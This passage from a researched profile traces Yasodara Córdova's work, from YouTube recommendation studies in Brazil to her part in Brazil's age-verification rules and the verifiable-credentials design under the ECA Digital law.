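Later researchers have tried to follow real viewers, and those studying American users after 2019 have generally found that YouTube rarely recommended extremist channels to people who did not already follow them. This is evidence against the idea that YouTube commonly turned ordinary viewers into extremists in those years. It is weaker evidence about Brazil before 2019, because YouTube changed its recommendations in between, after complaints that they pushed users towards extremism (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2022).

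For Brazil's 2022 election, researchers collected data from real users. They put more weight on the people making the videos in their report, which the University of Exeter summarised in *A network of channels tried to saturate YouTube with pro-Bolsonaro content* (2023). If a network of channels floods the site with similar material, a recommendation system with no political preference may still promote it. The 2019 maps could not separate the effect of the recommendation system from that of the channels, so they are best read as a record of what YouTube offered an anonymous visitor in Brazil at the time.

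Córdova also contributed to a third Times article, on 15 August 2019. The reporters had been puzzled by how conspiracy theories moved between YouTube and WhatsApp, and they called their conversation with her the first breakthrough. In the passage that Slashdot's *YouTube's Algorithms Blamed for Brazil's Dangerous Conspiracy Video Sharing on WhatsApp* reprints, she pointed out that many people in parts of Brazil cannot read well enough to use written news or text-based social media, so they rely on video and share it through WhatsApp. She had worked on Agência Brasil's series about illiteracy a decade earlier.

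Her explanation also shows a gap in the YouTube study, because a map of recommendations misses the videos people receive in messages from relatives. It complicates her fellowship topic too, since a WhatsApp group is close to the kind of private space she had wanted to protect. The privacy that protects dissidents also makes it hard for outsiders to correct false claims about cures.

### The World Bank and a master's degree

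In August 2019, the Times described Córdova as a former Berkman researcher, so she had probably left by then. She next worked at the World Bank on citizen engagement and "agile" methods, in which teams build software in short cycles and adjust it as people use it.

The investment fund Co-Develop, on whose committee she sits, says she was a fellow in the World Bank's governance sector. There she helped governments set up platforms for public participation and used new tools against corruption among civil servants. Both tasks follow from her consultations in Brasília and from Operação Serenata de Amor. But neither biography names a country or a project, and the World Bank's page on her lists no publications, so these sources don't show what she built or whether anyone used it.

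She then returned to the Kennedy School as a Mason Fellow. Unlike her earlier fellowships, this one involved studying for a master's degree. Most Mason Fellows are mid-career professionals from developing countries. According to Co-Develop, her fellowship was connected with the school's Ash Center, which studies democratic governance, and her degree was a master's in public administration. Córdova says she had a full scholarship. The degree is usually dated to 2022, though neither Co-Develop nor Córdova gives a year. If that date is right, she worked at the World Bank sometime between 2019 and 2022.

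## What has she done on digital identity and privacy, and what is her role now?

Córdova wrote an early series about online identity for Coding Rights, a Brazilian group that works on technology and human rights. She later joined unico IDtech, a company that sells identity checks. Co-Develop's undated biography calls her unico's head of privacy research. Identity Week lists her as principal privacy and digital identity researcher and credits her with leading work on privacy-enhancing technologies, which let a company use data while exposing less of it. Neither biography names a product or gives dates, so it is hard to tell how much her work changed what unico collected about people.

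### How a company checks a face

Banks and many other companies must verify customers' identities before letting them open an account or move money, a process known as "know your customer" (KYC). In a typical online check, the customer photographs an identity card and then takes a selfie. Software looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera, not a photograph, a mask or a fake video. It converts the selfie and the card photo into templates, which are sets of numbers describing each face, and compares them. If they are close enough, the company accepts that the customer is the person on the card.

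Software that estimates age also starts with a selfie, but it only guesses an age range and doesn't need to identify the person. ANPD's *Mecanismos de Aferição de Idade* (2026), draft guidance from Brazil's data protection agency, tells companies that estimate age this way to document that they create no identifying templates. A company that already owns KYC software may be tempted to identify users just to check whether they are 18.

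Córdova calls this the default path. In *Age verification, verifiable credentials, and the privacy tension rising from the debate*, an essay she published in April 2026 under the name yaso, she accepts that it works in a narrow sense. But she objects that it can create the sort of data collection that Brazil's new law on children online is supposed to prevent.

She also writes that she left a job in the KYC industry in March 2025, after years of work on biometrics. She doesn't name the employer, but it was probably unico, the only KYC company in her biographies. Her website also lists TikTok among the places where she has worked, but gives no date or job title.

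### The committee

The president signed the law, known as the ECA Digital, in September 2025, and the Presidência da República's *Decreto nº 12.880, de 18 de março de 2026* (2026) set out the detailed rules the following March. Services that offer things the law forbids to minors, such as pornography, alcohol or gambling, must verify their users' ages and can no longer rely on users ticking a box to say they are over 18.

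Córdova says that Lilian Cintra, the secretary for digital rights at the Ministry of Justice, invited her onto a technical committee on the subject, and that she started in April 2025. The date is plausible, because the ministry presented a plan of 45 measures to protect children that month and made age checks one of its priorities (Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública, *Aferição de Idade*, 2025). If she is right, the committee was working months before there was a law to regulate.

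Her membership of the advisory committee is easier to confirm. *Mecanismos de aferição de idade* (2026), which the Ministério da Justiça e Segurança Pública published in January, lists her among five outside experts. Three came from civil society groups and one was a juvenile court judge in Rio de Janeiro. Córdova appears only as "researcher", although by her own account she had been working at Dataprev since October. The list may just reflect her position when she was appointed.

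The report doesn't record who argued for what, so Córdova's essay is the only account of her influence on the decree. She says that her argument shifted the policy, and also credits the team's commitment to privacy. The ministry's public consultation received 70 contributions, 29 from companies and only three from academics, and several favoured the same technology as she did.

She argued that age verification is mainly a problem of privacy, censorship and infrastructure, and only secondarily one of child protection. She thinks child protection depends on treating it that way. A website can't identify children without checking adults too. If the check reveals names, a law meant for children also creates a record of what adults read and watch, and whoever builds the system decides how much is recorded. Some adults will avoid lawful material because of that record.

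### One check, step by step

She favours verifiable credentials, which are digitally signed statements about a person that others can check without seeing the documents behind them. Each credential involves an issuer, a holder and a verifier.

Suppose a 30-year-old woman wants to join a dating app that the decree closes to minors. The issuer is the government, which already has her date of birth. She proves her identity to the government once, and it sends her phone a short statement, signed with a secret key, that the holder is over 18. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has altered the statement.

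The app, which is the verifier, requests confirmation that she is over 18. If she, the holder, agrees, her phone sends the signed statement, and the app checks the signature without contacting the government. The government knows that she has a credential but not that she has joined a dating app, and the app confirms that she is an adult without receiving her name or birthday.

If she had sent a photo of her identity card instead, the app would also have received her full name, her parents' names, her place of birth, her taxpayer number and her picture, as Instituto Alana (2026), a Brazilian children's rights organisation, points out in its comments on the agency's draft.

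Córdova says all this holds when a credential is "implemented correctly". That condition matters because if the phone sends exactly the same signed statement to the dating app and to an online wine shop, the two companies can compare their records and see that they share a customer. ANPD recommends zero-knowledge proofs wherever they are technically possible. With such a proof, the phone shows that it holds a valid credential without handing it over, and if the proof is well designed, the two companies have nothing to match.

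### Where the system can leak

Córdova's essay is most useful on the parts of the system around the credential. She identifies several points where the issuer could learn more than it needs to.

The first is when the government issues the credential. If the woman's phone has to request a new one for every check, the government sees each request. Anyone with both sets of records could match a request at 11.42 at night to a dating account created at 11.43 and guess who opened it. A phone that collects its credential in advance avoids this.

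Renewal causes a similar problem, because someone whose credential expires weekly has to go back to the issuer every week. An adult stays over 18, so her credential can last a long time with little risk unless someone steals her phone. Teenagers are a harder case, because a credential stating that someone is between 13 and 17 becomes false on her eighteenth birthday. If it lists that day as its expiry date, every site she shows it to can work out when she was born.

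The last leak concerns revocation, when the issuer cancels a credential because it was stolen or issued by mistake. If an app checks with the government whether credential 5,817 is still valid, the government learns where its holder is. The app could instead download the whole list of cancelled credentials and look for the number itself, so the government learns only that the app fetched a list. This choice will matter in Brazil because the draft guidance requires a status check every time the user presents the credential.

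### What remains after deletion

Not everyone will use credentials, and the decree also allows checks based on documents and faces. A company that collects an identity document must delete the image immediately and irreversibly once it has the user's age. Córdova argues that a company can obey this rule and still keep what it learned from the image. For instance, its software might calculate a face template and a fraud score before deleting the photo of an identity card.

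She writes that the ban covers the document but not automatically everything derived from it. Article 24 of the decree is stricter. It forbids keeping the image, the copy "or the information", and using data from an age check for any other purpose, including behavioural profiles. Instituto Alana reads these rules, together with the law, as forbidding companies to train AI models on the data. Keeping a face template after the check would very likely be illegal too.

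Her practical point still holds, though, because an inspector who only looks for stored images won't find the template. She wants the data protection agency, which is in charge of certifying age-check systems, to look for derived data too, and to examine what issuers log and how they handle revocation. This may be awkward for the agency, which asks in its draft for records that auditors can inspect and, in one example, recommends that the company confirming users' ages keep technical logs. Detailed logs make a system easier to audit but also easier to use for tracking people, which article 24 prohibits.

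In two other places Córdova makes the decree sound stronger than it is. She says it prohibits continuous automated sharing of personal data, but the wording is "continuous, automated and unrestricted", so a company could argue that sharing with some limits is allowed. She also describes credentials as the decree's preferred way of signalling age, but that preference appears in article 25, which applies to how app stores and operating systems establish a user's age. The article doesn't require a dating app or a wine shop to prefer credentials when it runs its own check.

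### Dataprev's choice of technology

Córdova says the president of Dataprev invited her to join in October 2025 to work on cybersecurity. She found the company taking the default approach and argued instead for verifiable credentials, issued by the Ministry of Management and built on open software. She writes that the idea "gained traction".

The software is Inji, which issues, stores and checks credentials. It is part of MOSIP, an open-source project for national identity systems. Because the code is open, outsiders can look for the leaks she describes, and the government depends less on a single supplier.

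Córdova is the only source for her influence on this choice, and Dataprev was interested in Inji before she worked there. The trade news site Biometric Update reported in July 2025 that the company was exploring a proof of concept with Inji. Brazil was then introducing credentials that would let up to seven million farmers prove their land records to banks. Córdova may have persuaded Dataprev to use Inji for age checks when it was already considering the technology for other purposes, which would be a real contribution but a smaller one than introducing it.

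### Who gets left out, and who is in control

Instituto Alana broadly agrees with her. It wants credentials to be the first choice and age estimation from faces to be a last resort, partly because the software is less accurate on children, whom it is meant to identify. It also noticed that the agency's draft gives companies detailed requirements for face and document checks but mostly just describes credentials. Companies tend to choose the option with the clearest rules, so they could pass over credentials even though they are the safest technology. Alana had a seat on the same committee as Córdova, so its support is not entirely independent.

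The strongest objection to her case is that a credential based on official records doesn't help people those records don't cover. Many children have no photo ID, and Alana says this is more common in poor families and in Indigenous, riverside and quilombola communities (quilombolas are descendants of people who escaped slavery). Some contributors to the ministry's consultation defended face estimation because it needs no documents. Alana sensibly proposes offering alternatives alongside document checks, but this means some people will prove their age by more intrusive methods than others.

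Shared phones are another problem. In many Brazilian families, several people use one phone, and a credential on a mother's phone shows that she is an adult even when her child is using it. Requiring a PIN or face scan before each use would help, though children often know the PIN.

The consultation considered using gov.br, the federal government's login for public services, to confirm ages. Some contributors feared a state monopoly and others feared surveillance. Córdova's design deals fairly well with surveillance, provided the government closes the leaks, but it does less about monopoly. Even if cryptography stops a ministry from seeing where people use their credentials, the ministry can still refuse to issue one. Córdova's list of open questions includes who should issue credentials, under what authority, and how a platform in one country should treat a credential from another.

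The decree allows private alternatives and says that the Ministry of Management "may" offer a public one, free to citizens. According to Alerta Petrolina's *Projeto propõe diretrizes de privacidade para validação de idade na internet* (2026), bill 2410/26, which is before the Chamber of Deputies, would give priority to public login platforms such as gov.br for age checks. With an ordinary login, the website sends the user to the government's server every time, so the government can see which site the user is visiting. Unless the bill's backers want a different design, it could bring back the tracking that credentials are meant to avoid.

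### Where the pilot and the rules stand

In her April essay, Córdova described Dataprev's system as a testbed. On 17 June 2026, the government presented its plans at a workshop in Brasília with Dataprev and people from MOSIP. Coutinho (2026) reported in *ECA Digital acelera criação de infraestrutura nacional de credenciais verificáveis*, for the telecoms news site TeleSíntese, that the government was still putting the system together. Identity Week's reference that month to the "rollout" of a credentials platform was therefore premature, at least for age checks.

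Under the plans, the same system could later carry diplomas, professional licences, health records and proof of benefits, as well as proof of age. Officials intend to build it from parts they already have, including gov.br, the new national identity card and the country's official system for digital signatures, according to *Brasil prepara infraestrutura pública de credenciais verificáveis para ampliar confiança digital* (Coutinho, 2026). The system would spare people from repeatedly proving the same facts to universities, banks and hospitals. The wider range of credentials would also make any leak in the design more serious, because a log of someone's credentials would cover much more than their age.

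The data protection agency issued preliminary guidance in March 2026 and the longer draft in May, and Alana was still proposing changes to that draft in August. According to *ECA Digital and Age Verification* (2026), an article by Certta, which sells verification services, enforcement and sanctions start in January 2027. Córdova said at Certta's event in March that companies had grown comfortable with Brazil's general data protection law because nobody enforced it effectively, and that she hoped the ECA Digital would be different.

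### Her present role

The sources disagree about whether Córdova still works at Dataprev.

| Date | Source | What it gives as her role |
|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2026 | Certta, on its event | Researcher and consultant |
| 11 April 2026 | Córdova's essay | Work at Dataprev, mostly in the past tense |
| 8 June 2026 | Identity Week | Deputy director for privacy and cybersecurity at Dataprev |
| 16 November 2026 | Córdova's website | No mention of Dataprev; occasional consulting and a seat on Co-Develop's investment board |

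Of the four, only the June biography presents the Dataprev job as current. Conferences often collect biographies months in advance, so it may have been out of date when it was published. The other evidence is also inconclusive, because she may have spoken in a personal capacity, and her website is unfinished, with notes to herself where she means to add projects. She had probably left Dataprev by November 2026, and perhaps as early as March, but no newer evidence settles the question.

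The only current post she lists is her seat at Co-Develop, a fund that pays for digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems such as those for identity and payments. She says she helps decide what the fund supports. She describes Inji as digital public infrastructure, so her enthusiasm for it is consistent with this role.

Córdova also lists AI governance as one of her fields. She defines it as the question of who decides how automated systems are used on people, "and what evidence they owe the public". She sees her job as helping the people who write the rules and the people who write the code understand each other, and she wants public institutions to adopt AI without handing over their judgment to it. That part of her website has a space for examples, but none are listed yet. Operação Serenata de Amor would be an obvious one, since it published the reasons for Rosie's flags.
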